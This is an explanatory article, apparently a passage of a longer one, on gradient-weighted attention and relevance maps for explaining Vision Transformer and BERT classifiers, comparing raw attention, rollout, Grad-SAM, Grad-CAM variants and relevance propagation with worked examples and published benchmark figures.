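# Gradient-weighted attention maps for explaining Transformer classifiers, and which layers they should use

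## How a Transformer classifier reaches its answer, and what a relevance map shows

A relevance map explains one decision by a classifier. It gives every patch of an image, or every word of a text, a number for how strongly that part supports a chosen class, such as "dog" or "positive review". For Transformers, the neural-network design behind most language models and many image models, researchers often build these maps from attention weights, which are numbers the network computes in every layer when it mixes information between parts of its input. Attention weights are the same whichever class is chosen, so gradient-weighted attention maps multiply them by a derivative of the chosen class's score to make the result depend on the class. These maps can use the last layer or all layers, and understanding that choice requires knowing how the classifier computes its score.

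### From an image or a sentence to a class score

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer (ViT), which handles patches of an image the way earlier Transformers handled words. For example, it cuts a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph of a dog and a cat into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch is 16 by 16 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes a list of 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns each list into a vector, and the model adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The model also puts an extra vector, the [CLS] token, at the front, so the photograph becomes a sequence of 197 tokens. The [CLS] token starts out the same for every image, and the classifier uses only its final state.

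The sequence passes through a stack of blocks, 12 of them in the model size called ViT-Base. Each block begins with self-attention. From every token's vector the block computes three shorter ones, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying with learned matrices. The dot product of token *i*'s query with token *j*'s key measures how well the two match, and a softmax turns each row of these products into positive weights that sum to 1:

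$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right),\qquad O=AV$$

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values as rows, and *d* is the length of one query. Row *i* of the attention map *A* contains token *i*'s weight on each token, and row *i* of the output *O* is the value vectors averaged with those weights. A block runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. It then joins their outputs and multiplies the result by one more matrix. ViT-Base has 12 blocks of 12 heads, so one photograph produces 144 attention maps of 197 by 197 entries.

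The block does not replace the old vectors with the output of attention. It adds the output to them, and this addition is the residual connection. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately, with no exchange between tokens, and a second residual connection adds that result as well. With LN for layer normalization, which rescales each vector, MSA for multi-head self-attention and MLP for the feed-forward network, a block turns its input *z* into *z″* in two steps:

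$$z'=\mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z))+z,\qquad z''=\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'))+z'$$

After the last block, the classification head uses only the [CLS] vector *y*, not the other 196 vectors. In a fine-tuned ViT, the head is a single linear layer, so the score for class *c* is $s_c=w_c\cdot y+b_c$, with one weight vector $w_c$ per class. A final softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

BERT-style text classifiers work in almost the same way. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) splits text into pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000, so that common words stay whole and rare ones break into parts. The sentence "The acting saves a dull script." becomes nine tokens: [CLS], six words, the full stop and an end marker, [SEP]. Each token's starting vector is the sum of three learned vectors, which represent the word piece, its position and which of two possible input sentences it belongs to.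 Like ViT-Base, BERT-base has 12 blocks with 12 attention heads each, and vectors of length 768. For sentiment classification, its classification head has two rows of weights, one for "positive" and one for "negative".

### Logit, gradient and relevance map

The logit of class *c* is its score $s_c$ before the last softmax. Explanations usually start from this logit, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among input features, defines the problem in terms of it. Probabilities are awkward to explain because each one depends on the logits of all the classes, so the probability of "dog" rises when the logit of "cat" falls, even if the logit of "dog" stays the same.

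The gradient of a logit with respect to a number inside the network is the rate at which the logit changes when that number changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every internal number, including each entry of each attention map. By itself, a gradient measures only sensitivity. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) point out in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that a car classifier's gradients show which changes would make an image more or less car-like, whereas a user usually wants to know what in the image counts as evidence for a car.

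A relevance map is meant to answer the user's question. For the sentence above, the map for "positive" should ideally mark "saves", and the map for "negative" should mark "dull". For an image, the raw result is a list of 196 scores. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, arrange these scores in a 14-by-14 grid and enlarge it to the size of the photograph by interpolation, so the smooth heatmaps contain no detail finer than a patch.

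### Two maps from attention alone

The simplest map is raw attention. It takes the [CLS] row of the attention map in the final block, averaged over the *H* heads. Numbering the blocks from the input, so that block *L* is the final one, the score of patch *j* is

$$r_j=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{(L,h)}_{\mathrm{[CLS]},\,j}$$

The problem is that by the final block, position *j* holds information from other patches as well as patch *j*, because every earlier block has mixed the tokens. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image ViT's attention reaches. They found that some heads span most of the image even in the lowest blocks, and that most heads do in the second half of the network.

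Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace this mixing back to the input. Their reasoning starts from the residual connection. If a block adds attention's output to what came in, and one ignores everything else in the block, then the new vectors are $(\bar A+I)$ times the old ones, where $\bar A$ is the attention map averaged over heads and *I* is the identity matrix. Halving this makes the rows sum to 1 again. Multiplying the blocks together gives the rollout matrix *R*:

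$$\hat A^{(b)}=\tfrac12\bar A^{(b)}+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=\hat A^{(L)}\hat A^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)}$$

The map is the [CLS] row of *R*. Each entry is the sum of the strengths of all paths from a patch to the [CLS] token, where a path's strength is the product of the weights along it.

A model with two blocks and three tokens is small enough to compute by hand. Let the tokens be [CLS], a patch that shows the dog and a patch that shows the cat, in that order. Suppose that the early block has the head-averaged map on the left below. Halving it and adding half the identity gives the matrix on the right:

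$$\bar A^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.2&0.6\\0.2&0.2&0.6\\0.4&0.2&0.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat A^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.1&0.3\\0.1&0.6&0.3\\0.2&0.1&0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

In the final block only the [CLS] row matters. Let it be (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), which becomes (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) after the same step. The rollout scores are then

- dog patch: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.25
- cat patch: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34

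and the remaining 0.41 stays with [CLS] itself. Raw attention would have put the dog patch far ahead, 0.6 to 0.2. Rollout reverses the order, mainly because the [CLS] token had already drawn heavily on the cat patch in the early block (0.18 of the 0.34 comes this way), and partly because the vector at the dog's position had as well. Chefer and colleagues write rollout without the halving. That doubles every factor, so the scores here would be four times as large, with the same ranking.

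Abnar and Zuidema tested raw attention and rollout on a small six-block Transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token, recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed, and correlated those changes with the attention scores. For raw attention, the rank correlation was 0.69 in the first block, between −0.11 and 0.10 in the next three, and 0.29 in the final one. For rollout, it rose steadily from 0.32 in the first block to 0.71 in the final one. This fits the account of mixing, in which first-block attention still refers to actual words but final-block attention has to be traced back to them. Rollout's advantage was much smaller on a more ordinary classifier, DistilBERT (a compressed BERT) fine-tuned on film-review sentiment, where the final-block correlation with input gradients was 0.09 for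 raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

### Why "dog" and "cat" get the same map

Raw attention and rollout use only attention maps, which the network computes before the head produces any class score. Explaining "cat" instead of "dog" means using $w_{\text{cat}}$ instead of $w_{\text{dog}}$ in the head, but neither vector appears in either formula. Both methods therefore produce the same relevance map for every class on a given input. The same is true of any other method that uses only attention maps, whichever blocks it uses and however it combines them.

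Raw attention also leaves out the value vectors. Each token contributes its attention weight times its value vector to an attention head's output, so a large weight has no effect on the logit if the classification head does not use that value. Suppose that in the final block of the toy model, leaving aside normalization and the feed-forward network, each unit of attention from [CLS] to the dog's position adds 3 to the "dog" logit and subtracts 2 from the "cat" logit. With a weight of 0.6, that position adds 1.8 to "dog" and subtracts 1.2 from "cat". Raw attention is 0.6 for both classes, and it cannot show a negative contribution because softmax outputs are never negative. Chefer and colleagues observe that rollout can give a token a high score by adding up contributions that should have cancelled. The multipliers 3 and −2 are the gradients of the two logits with respect to that one attention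 weight, and gradient weighting adds this information to the map.

Rollout also ignores the feed-forward networks, which can amplify or suppress what attention has delivered. It fixes the residual connection's share at one half in every block, whatever the actual sizes of the vectors, and it averages the heads, which assumes that they all matter equally. Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge making many simplifying assumptions, and Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method rests on some. Rollout's assumptions are a problem because they remove the class from the explanation.

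### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers already disagreed about whether attention explains predictions before ViT existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, and gave them a single attention layer before the output. They first compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. The rank correlation with gradients averaged 0.37 on IMDb film reviews (1 would be an identical ranking) and was around 0.1 on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. When they replaced the recurrent network with an encoder that processes each word without its context, the correlations on the classification tasks rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. They also often found different attention weights that gave the same prediction. For one negative review, the output was 0.01 both with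 the original weights, which highlighted "waste", and with substitute weights that highlighted "was".

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected mainly to the second experiment. They argued that a trained component computes the attention weights, so altering them by hand for one text at a time does not show that any trained model would behave that way. They also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false. On two news datasets, they found that a model with uniform weights did about as well as one with learned attention (F1 scores of 0.960 and 0.964 on one of them), so changing the weights there could prove little. For a fairer test, they trained whole models to reach the same predictions with different attention, then used the weights from each model to guide a simple network without context. On IMDb, the ordinary weights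 gave an F1 score of 0.905 and the adversarial ones 0.700, but on a medical dataset about anemia the two performed equally well.

I take Wiegreffe and Pinter to have shown that learned attention weights carry real information about which words matter.

They accepted the correlation results, though, and these apply more directly to Transformers, which mix context in every block. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered attention weights in trained text classifiers and observed how the predictions changed. In many cases, ranking the weights by gradient predicted the effects better than ranking them by size, which suggests gradients as a possible remedy.

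### How researchers score a map

A map's faithfulness and its localization need separate measures. Faithfulness is how well the map agrees with what drives the model, and localization is how well it agrees with the position of the object or of the evidence that people marked. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier relies on the road, a map that marks the road is faithful but scores lower on localization. The first four measures below concern faithfulness, and the last four concern localization. AUC stands for the area under a curve.

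| Measure | How to compute it | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Positive perturbation AUC | Mask pixels from the highest score to the lowest and take the area under the curve of the model's accuracy. | Lower |
| Negative perturbation AUC | Do the same from the lowest score to the highest. | Higher |
| Deletion AUC | Remove the highest-scoring pixels first and take the area under the curve of the class probability. | Lower |
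| AOPC (area over the perturbation curve) | Remove the highest-scoring regions first and average the fall in the class score over all steps and images. | Higher |
| Segmentation mIoU (mean intersection over union) | Cut the map at a threshold, divide the area it shares with the true object mask by the area that either covers, and average. | Higher |
| Segmentation mAP (mean average precision) | Use the scores to rank pixels as object or background, and summarize precision over all thresholds. | Higher |
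| Pointing game | Count a hit when the highest-scoring point lies inside the object's box, and divide hits by hits plus misses. | Higher |
| Token-F1 | Compare the top-scoring tokens with the words that people marked as the reason for the label (the human rationale), and take the harmonic mean of precision and recall. | Higher |

For AOPC, *Exploiting auto-encoders and segmentation methods for middle-level explanations of image classification systems* (2021) gives the formula

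$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\right)\right\rangle$$

where, in this formula only, *L* is the number of removal steps, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after *k* of them, *f* is the class score and the angle brackets average over images. All four faithfulness measures depend on how one blanks out a pixel, a weakness that matters when comparing close results. Numbers from different measures do not convert into one another either, as Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, stress in their review of heatmap methods.

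Chefer and colleagues set the protocol for several of these tests on Transformers. Their perturbation tests erase 10% to 90% of the pixels in each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which span 1,000 classes. For segmentation, they use 4,276 ImageNet images with object masks. For text, they use film reviews with human rationales and take the map's top 10 to 80 tokens as the predicted rationale. They run the perturbation tests twice, once with maps for the class the model predicts and once with maps for the correct class. They report raw attention and rollout only in the first run, because those methods produce the same map for every class.

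## Multiplying attention by its gradient within one block

The gradient of a class score can separate "dog" from "cat", which attention weights cannot do. The simplest way to combine the two in one map is to multiply them. Serrano and Smith also ranked attention weights by this product in the tests that favoured gradients over attention weights. They went down each ranking, setting weights to zero one at a time until the classifier's decision changed. For most models, less total weight had to be removed when they ranked by the gradient or the product than when they ranked by the attention weights themselves. The difference was often about 0.25, out of a total of 1. In 14 of the 24 models, however, ranking by the gradient found fewer cases than ranking by weight where removing a single weight was enough to change the decision.

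*Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) turned the product of attention and its gradient into a method for any Transformer. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (Cui and Fan, 2026) lists uses of the method in ultrasound diagnosis, genome sequencing and the detection of faked audio, as well as many later explanation methods built on the same formula.

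### The steps

1. Run the classifier on the input and keep the attention map $A^{(h)}$ of every head.
2. Choose a class *c* and take its logit $s_c$.
3. Run one backward pass from $s_c$ to each attention map. This gives the attention gradient $\nabla A^{(h)}$, a matrix of the same size as $A^{(h)}$.
4. Multiply the two matrices entry by entry.
5. Set the negative products to zero.
6. Average over the *H* heads.

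In one line, with ⊙ for the entry-by-entry product and a raised plus sign for the removal of negative values:

$$\bar A_c=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\nabla A^{(h)}\odot A^{(h)}\right)^{+}$$

A map from the final block alone is the [CLS] row of this matrix without the entry for [CLS] itself, which leaves one score per patch. A map for another class requires repeating steps 2 to 6 with that class's logit.

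Some papers apply the plus sign to the gradient instead of to the product. The result is the same because softmax outputs are never negative, so multiplying by them cannot flip the gradient's sign.

In the final block, only the [CLS] row of the gradient-weighted attention map can be nonzero. The classification head receives only the [CLS] vector, so the other tokens' attention rows in that block cannot affect the logit, and their gradients are exactly zero. In earlier blocks, every row can matter because later attention can carry the information to [CLS].

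### What the product measures

Take one head in the final block and write $A_j$ for the attention from [CLS] to token *j*. The head's output at the [CLS] position is the weighted average of the value vectors, $o=\sum_j A_j v_j$. Let *g* be the gradient of the class logit with respect to *o*. It takes in everything that happens to the head's output afterwards, including the feed-forward network and the weight vector of the chosen class. Since $A_j$ enters *o* only as a multiplier of $v_j$, the chain rule gives

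$$\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A_j}=g\cdot v_j,\qquad A_j\,\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A_j}=g\cdot(A_jv_j)$$

Token *j* adds the vector $A_jv_j$ to the head's output, and the dot product with *g* converts that vector into units of the logit. The product is therefore token *j*'s contribution to the class score, to first order. Unlike raw attention, it takes the value vectors into account and can be negative.

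The derivation is standard. *FlashAttention* (2022), which presents a fast way to compute attention on graphics processors, gives this derivation in an appendix because training requires the same gradients. The appendix also shows that the signed products, summed over all tokens, equal $g\cdot o$, the first-order effect of the head's whole output. Before any clipping, the map therefore divides this effect among the tokens.

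Taking the dot product of a value vector with its gradient gives the same number. In the final block, the gradient of the logit with respect to $v_j$ is $A_jg$, so the dot product is $A_j(g\cdot v_j)$. *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (2026) makes this point about Grad-ECLIP, a method for explaining the image-text model CLIP. It argues that weighting attention by gradients gives the same result as weighting features by gradients if one treats the layer as a single head and ignores the residual connection.

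The restriction to first order matters. Cui and Fan illustrate it with a simplified model of three tokens and three single-head attention layers, with residual connections but no feed-forward networks or normalization. The model's output is 0.0955. When they add the identity matrix to each attention map and multiply by the gradient, the products sum to 0.0955 in every layer. The match is exact because the model is linear. In the last layer, 0.0572 of the output comes through the attention map and 0.0383 comes through the residual connection, from information already in the [CLS] token. A map of the attention products alone omits the residual contribution.

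A real classifier is not linear. Suppose the logit rises with a patch's contribution up to some level and then stays flat. Beyond that level the gradient is zero, so the product is zero too, although removing the patch altogether would lower the logit. Cui and Fan object to gradient-weighted attention because it can therefore give no score to an input that makes a difference. Integrated gradients avoids the problem for ordinary features by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. Cui and Fan argue that this method does not carry over to attention maps taken by themselves, because the model computes those maps from the features and the two cannot vary independently.

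### A worked example

Suppose the [CLS] token attends to three patches, showing a dog, a sofa and a cat, with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 (ignoring its attention to itself). The patches' value vectors are (−1, 3), (2, 0.5) and (4, −2). The "cat" logit depends only on the first coordinate of the head's output and the "dog" logit only on the second, each with gradient 1. The gradient for each attention weight is then a coordinate of that patch's value vector, the first for "cat" and the second for "dog".

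| Patch | Attention | Gradient for "cat" | Product for "cat" | Gradient for "dog" | Product for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.6 | −1 | −0.6 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Sofa | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Cat | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | 0.4 | | 1.75 |

The head's output is (0.4, 1.75), which matches the two sums. Raw attention ranks the dog patch first for both classes. The product also ranks it first for "dog" but counts it as evidence against "cat". After clipping, the map for "cat" is (0, 0.6, 0.4) and the map for "dog" is (1.8, 0.15, 0).

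In the map for "cat", the sofa patch scores higher than the cat patch. The cat patch has twice the gradient, but the sofa patch gets three times as much attention, so the sofa patch contributed more to the "cat" logit in this head. If the map looks wrong to a person, the classifier may be at fault.

### Softmax ties the weights together

The derivative $\partial s_c/\partial A_j$ describes what happens when one attention weight changes and the others stay fixed. In the model that never happens, because each row sums to 1 and more attention for one patch means less for the rest. What the model can change is the match score $m_j$ that goes into the softmax, and the gradient there is

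$$\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial m_j}=A_j\Big(\nabla A_j-\sum_k A_k\nabla A_k\Big)$$

as the appendix of *FlashAttention* also derives. The bracket compares token *j*'s gradient with the attention-weighted average over all tokens. For "dog" that average is 1.75, and the three values become

- dog patch: 0.6 × (3 − 1.75) = 0.75
- sofa: 0.3 × (0.5 − 1.75) = −0.375
- cat patch: 0.1 × (−2 − 1.75) = −0.375

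The number for the sofa has changed from 0.15 to −0.375. With the attention it received, the sofa added a little to the "dog" logit. Giving it more attention would lower the logit, because most of the extra attention would come from the dog patch, which adds six times as much per unit of attention. Gradient-weighted attention measures what the sofa contributed with the attention it received, but it is easy to misread as the effect of giving the sofa more.

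Because attention weights sum to one, zero is also a less natural dividing line than it seems. If we add 2 to the second coordinate of all three value vectors, the head's output for "dog" rises by 2 however the model distributes its attention, so the change doesn't indicate which patch matters. Yet each product rises by twice its attention weight, giving 3, 0.75 and 0. A component shared by all value vectors therefore adds a scaled copy of raw attention to the map, which can turn a patch from negative to positive. The gradient with respect to the match scores does not change.

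### Removing the negative values

After clipping, the products no longer add up to the head's first-order effect. In the example, the clipped products for "cat" add up to 1.0, while the actual effect is 0.4. Clipping also makes the order of operations matter when there are several heads. Suppose the first head's products for "cat" are still −0.6 at the dog patch and 0.4 at the cat patch, and a second head's are 0.5 and −0.1.

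| Patch | Head 1 | Head 2 | Clip, then average | Average, then clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Cat | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 |

Clipping before averaging ranks the dog patch above the cat patch as evidence for "cat", while averaging first removes the dog patch. To first order, the heads' effects on the logit add, so the average reflects their net contribution. Clipping first keeps each head's positive contributions and discards the negative ones. Chefer and colleagues clip first, and the only reason they give is that their earlier method did too.

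Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, asked why nearly everyone keeps only the positive part. They suspect it became a habit, and compared it with two alternatives on ViT-Base, combining all blocks each time. Absolute gradients gave much the same heatmap for whichever class they tested, which makes sense because absolute values don't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Signed gradients worked well on pictures with two kinds of animal, where one animal came out positive and the other negative, with less background noise than in the positive-only map. On pictures with a single object, the signed maps failed to cover it. Cui and colleagues suggest that all 1,000 classes then rely on the same region, leaving no separate region for negative evidence. They address this by turning the picture into one with two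 classes.

These comparisons use example heatmaps, so they show what can go wrong better than they show how often it happens. They do suggest that clipping negative values makes the maps worse when the image also contains a competing class, which is when a class-specific map is most useful. Some methods, such as BiCAM, keep the negative values.

### Grad-SAM and its ablation

The clearest numbers on what each ingredient adds come from text. Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, scored the words of a text by the same clipped product, averaged over everything: all *L* blocks, all *H* heads and all *N* rows. With row *i* standing for the token that draws information and column *j* for the token that supplies it, the score of word *j* is

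$$r_j=\frac{1}{LHN}\sum_{b=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[A^{(b,h)}\odot\left(\nabla A^{(b,h)}\right)^{+}\right]_{ij}$$

Barkan and colleagues write this as a sum along a row, because they read entry *ij* as the attention that token *i* receives from token *j*. But their formula for the attention map puts the queries in the rows, so implementers should check whether to sum over rows or columns. The ranking excludes special tokens such as [CLS] and [SEP].

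They clip because they found many attention weights in BERT-base that were close to zero and had negative gradients. Each contributes almost nothing, but there are so many that their sum can cancel the few large positive products.

They fine-tuned BERT-base on four datasets: the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and IMDB, both for the sentiment of film reviews, AG News, which sorts news articles into four topics, and MultiRC, where the model judges whether an answer to a question about a passage is true. One test masks the 20% of words with the highest scores and records how far accuracy falls. They call this AOPC, although it uses a single removal step. Higher is better:

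| Ranking of words by | SST | AG News | IMDB | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | .113 | .118 | .047 | .093 |
| Gradient of attention | .072 | .109 | .031 | .113 |
| Clipped gradient of attention | .179 | .132 | .059 | .120 |
| Attention × gradient | .152 | .120 | .052 | .103 |
| Attention × clipped gradient (Grad-SAM) | .195 | .140 | .065 | .122 |
| [CLS] attention | .165 | .177 | .055 | .082 |

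Clipping makes the largest difference. On SST it raises the score of the gradient alone from .072 to .179, and that of the product of gradient and attention from .152 to .195. Multiplying the clipped gradient by attention adds only .016 on SST and between .002 and .008 on the other datasets, so the clipped gradient alone accounts for most of Grad-SAM's lead over plain attention. The table gives no error bars, and I would not put much weight on a difference of .002.

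The paper says that Grad-SAM outperforms the other methods, but its table has an exception. On AG News, removing the words chosen by plain [CLS] attention did more damage than removing Grad-SAM's, with scores of .177 and .140. That gap is larger than Grad-SAM's lead over the clipped gradient anywhere in the table. Grad-SAM's words were slightly better at preserving the topic in the second test, where Barkan and colleagues kept only the top 20% of words on AG News and masked the rest. The classifier's F1 score was .921 with Grad-SAM's words and .911 with those of [CLS] attention, compared with .942 for the full text.

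The case for clipping also depends on Grad-SAM summing every row of 144 attention maps, which lets many small negative terms accumulate. Without clipping, each token's column sum equals the dot product of its value vector and that vector's gradient, added over heads and blocks. This quantity is sensible, but it ranks words badly here. A map from one [CLS] row has far fewer terms, and the ablation does not show that clipping helps as much there.

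### One name for many methods: Grad-CAM

Much of the literature refers to combinations of attention and gradients as Grad-CAM, the name of an older heatmap method for convolutional networks. These networks process an image through stacks of small filters, and each filter, or channel, produces a grid of activations. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get one weight per channel, sums the grids using those weights, and sets negative values in the sum to zero. A ViT has no such grids, so anyone applying Grad-CAM to one has to choose a substitute.

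One choice is to treat the attention heads as the channels. Chefer and colleagues did this for the Grad-CAM baseline in their 2020 paper. They took the final block's [CLS] row from each of the 12 heads, arranged it as a grid, and weighted each head by its mean gradient. In the worked example, the mean gradient for "cat" is (−1 + 2 + 4)/3, about 1.67, and multiplying the attention weights by it gives 1.0, 0.5 and 0.17. The dog patch is on top again. With a single head, this method can only rescale raw attention or, if the mean is negative, blank it out. With 12 heads, it can shift weight between them, but within each head the class has no influence on which patch stands out.

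Another option is to use token features, which are the vectors of the patch tokens at some point in a block, with each of their 768 coordinates as a channel. These features have to come from before the final block's attention step. Chefer and colleagues note that the gradient at the model's last output is zero for every token except [CLS], so a map built there would be empty. The widely used library pytorch-grad-cam takes the features after a block's first layer normalization, where the patches can still influence [CLS].

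Several papers also give the name Grad-CAM to the entry-by-entry product of attention and gradient, which has no averaged channel weights at all.

In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched three open sources of computer-vision and machine-learning papers from 2021 onward and found 175 that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to a ViT-type model. Of these, 101 cited only the original method or its relatives for convolutional networks, and 13 cited nothing. Only 26 justified the adaptation or explicitly cited an earlier one, and those 26 used 13 distinct methods. Wall and colleagues estimate that varying the block, the tensor and the weighting gives well over 100 plausible "Grad-CAM" maps for a standard ViT-Base. When they drew many of these maps for a single photograph of a terrier, some highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some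 looked almost like a negative of the dog.

The audit covers a limited set of publishers and assesses how well authors report their methods, not which map is most faithful. The audit still matters in practice, because a claim that a method "beats Grad-CAM" on a ViT means little without knowing which version of Grad-CAM it was compared with.

The best-known comparison uses ImageNet perturbation tests. In the positive test, where a lower AUC is better, the head-weighting baseline of Chefer and colleagues scored 34.06, worse than raw attention at 23.99. Given the example above, this result counts against averaged head weights but is little evidence about gradients. The entry-by-entry product scored 17.32 in their 2021 paper, but that map combines all 12 blocks, so it is fairer to compare it with rollout, which also combines them but uses no gradients and scored 20.05. In the negative test, where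 higher is better, the product scored 54.61 and rollout 53.10. Gradients therefore account for a modest part of the improvement. Using the gradient for the correct class instead of the predicted one lowers the positive AUC further, to 16.72, an improvement that no class-blind map could make. Replacing the attention weights with relevance scores changes these numbers only slightly.

### Weighting the heads

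Gradient-weighted attention already gives heads unequal weight. If the classifier makes little use of a head's output, *g* is small for that head, and so are the products of attention and gradient. Some methods nevertheless add an explicit weight per head, which they compute from gradients without training.

*GMAR* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2025) weights each head in rollout by the size of its attention gradient instead of averaging the heads equally. The size is either the sum of absolute values (L1) or the root of the sum of squares (L2), divided by the total over heads. Both measures discard the sign, so a head whose attention strongly lowers the class score counts as much as one whose attention raises it. As in Grad-CAM, the class can affect only the relative weights of the heads. On a ViT-Large fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, GMAR beat rollout on all four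 measures. With L1 weights, for example, deletion AUC fell from 12.17 to 10.62. Results against Grad-CAM were mixed. Grad-CAM had the better deletion AUC, 10.09, and in 65.8% of cases the model was more confident when given only the part of the image that the map kept, compared with 56.1% for GMAR. GMAR did better on insertion, which adds the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how quickly confidence rises (12.15 against 10.75).

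*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) keeps the clipped product but weights each head. For each head, Shen divides the sum of the clipped products by the sum of the positive gradients, then passes the ratios through a softmax to get the weights. The ratio is the head's average attention over the places where more attention would help, weighted by their gradients. Multiplying all of a head's gradients by the same positive number doesn't change the ratio, so it measures how much the head attends to those places, while the product still reflects the size of the gradients. Shen tested this on a vision-language model with 32 billion parameters, comparing its maps with those of people who had marked where they looked to answer a question. Replacing the weights with a simple average slightly lowered the rank correlation with the human maps, from 0.250 to 0.234. This comparison measures agreement with people, not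 faithfulness to the model.

*Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) combines head-weighted attention with the magnitudes of both gradients and token vectors. It also gives little weight to blocks that mostly pass their input along unchanged, so the weighting within a block also helps determine how much that block counts relative to others.

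## Weighting propagated relevance by gradients: the method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf

Before Chefer, Gur and Wolf proposed multiplying attention weights by gradients, they proposed a method that multiplies relevance scores by gradients. They posted it in 2020, presented it at the CVPR conference in 2021, and later called it Transformer attribution. A relevance score is a share of the class score, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) computes it by working backward from the output under fixed rules. Transformer attribution therefore needs one backward pass for gradients and another for relevance. Much of the work is in repairing the standard LRP rules, which fail in a Transformer.

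### The relevance rule and conservation

Propagation starts at the output, with a relevance of 1 for the chosen class and 0 for every other class. It then moves back one layer at a time and divides the relevance of each output among the inputs that produced it. For a layer with inputs $x_j$ and outputs $y_i$, the general rule is

$$R(x_j)=\sum_i x_j\,\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{R(y_i)}{y_i}$$

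In a linear layer, $y_i=\sum_j w_{ij}x_j$, so $x_j\,\partial y_i/\partial x_j$ is simply the term $w_{ij}x_j$. Each input receives relevance in proportion to its term in the sum. Because the terms add up to the output, the shares add up to $R(y_i)$, and the total is the same before and after the layer:

$$\sum_j R(x_j)=\sum_i R(y_i)$$

This is conservation, and it is what allows a relevance score to count as part of a whole. (A bias weakens it slightly, since some of the output then comes from no input.)

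When the terms have opposite signs, a proportional share can be larger than the relevance being divided. Suppose the inputs are (2, −1, 1) and the weights are (1, −1, −2). The terms are 2, 1 and −2, and the output is their sum, 1. If the output has relevance 1, the inputs receive 2, 1 and −2. These shares would grow without limit as the sum of the terms approached zero.

The common LRP rule avoids the problem by keeping only positive inputs and positive weights. That suits networks with ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. ViT and BERT use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that also produces negative values. In the example, the common rule would give everything to the first input and nothing to the second, although the second input and its weight are both negative and their product raises the output. Chefer and colleagues instead keep every positive product,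 whatever the signs of its two factors:

$$R(x_j)=\sum_i\frac{(w_{ij}x_j)^+}{\sum_k (w_{ik}x_k)^+}\,R(y_i)$$

The three inputs now receive 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which still add up to 1.

### Where residual sums and attention products fail

A linear layer combines activations with fixed weights, so all the relevance goes to the activations. Residual connections and attention combine two sets of activations, so the relevance must be divided between them. For these two operations, Chefer and colleagues apply the general rule, including both its positive and negative terms, to each set in turn.

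In a residual sum $u+v$, entry $u_j$ receives the fraction $u_j/(u_j+v_j)$ of the relevance and $v_j$ receives the rest. Conservation holds, but each share can be far larger in magnitude than the relevance being divided. Chefer and colleagues give the example $u=e^a$ and $v=1-e^a$, which sum to 1 for any *a*. If the sum has relevance 1 and *a* = 5, *u* receives 148.4 and *v* receives −147.4. ViT-Base has 24 residual sums, so values like these could grow further as relevance propagates backward.

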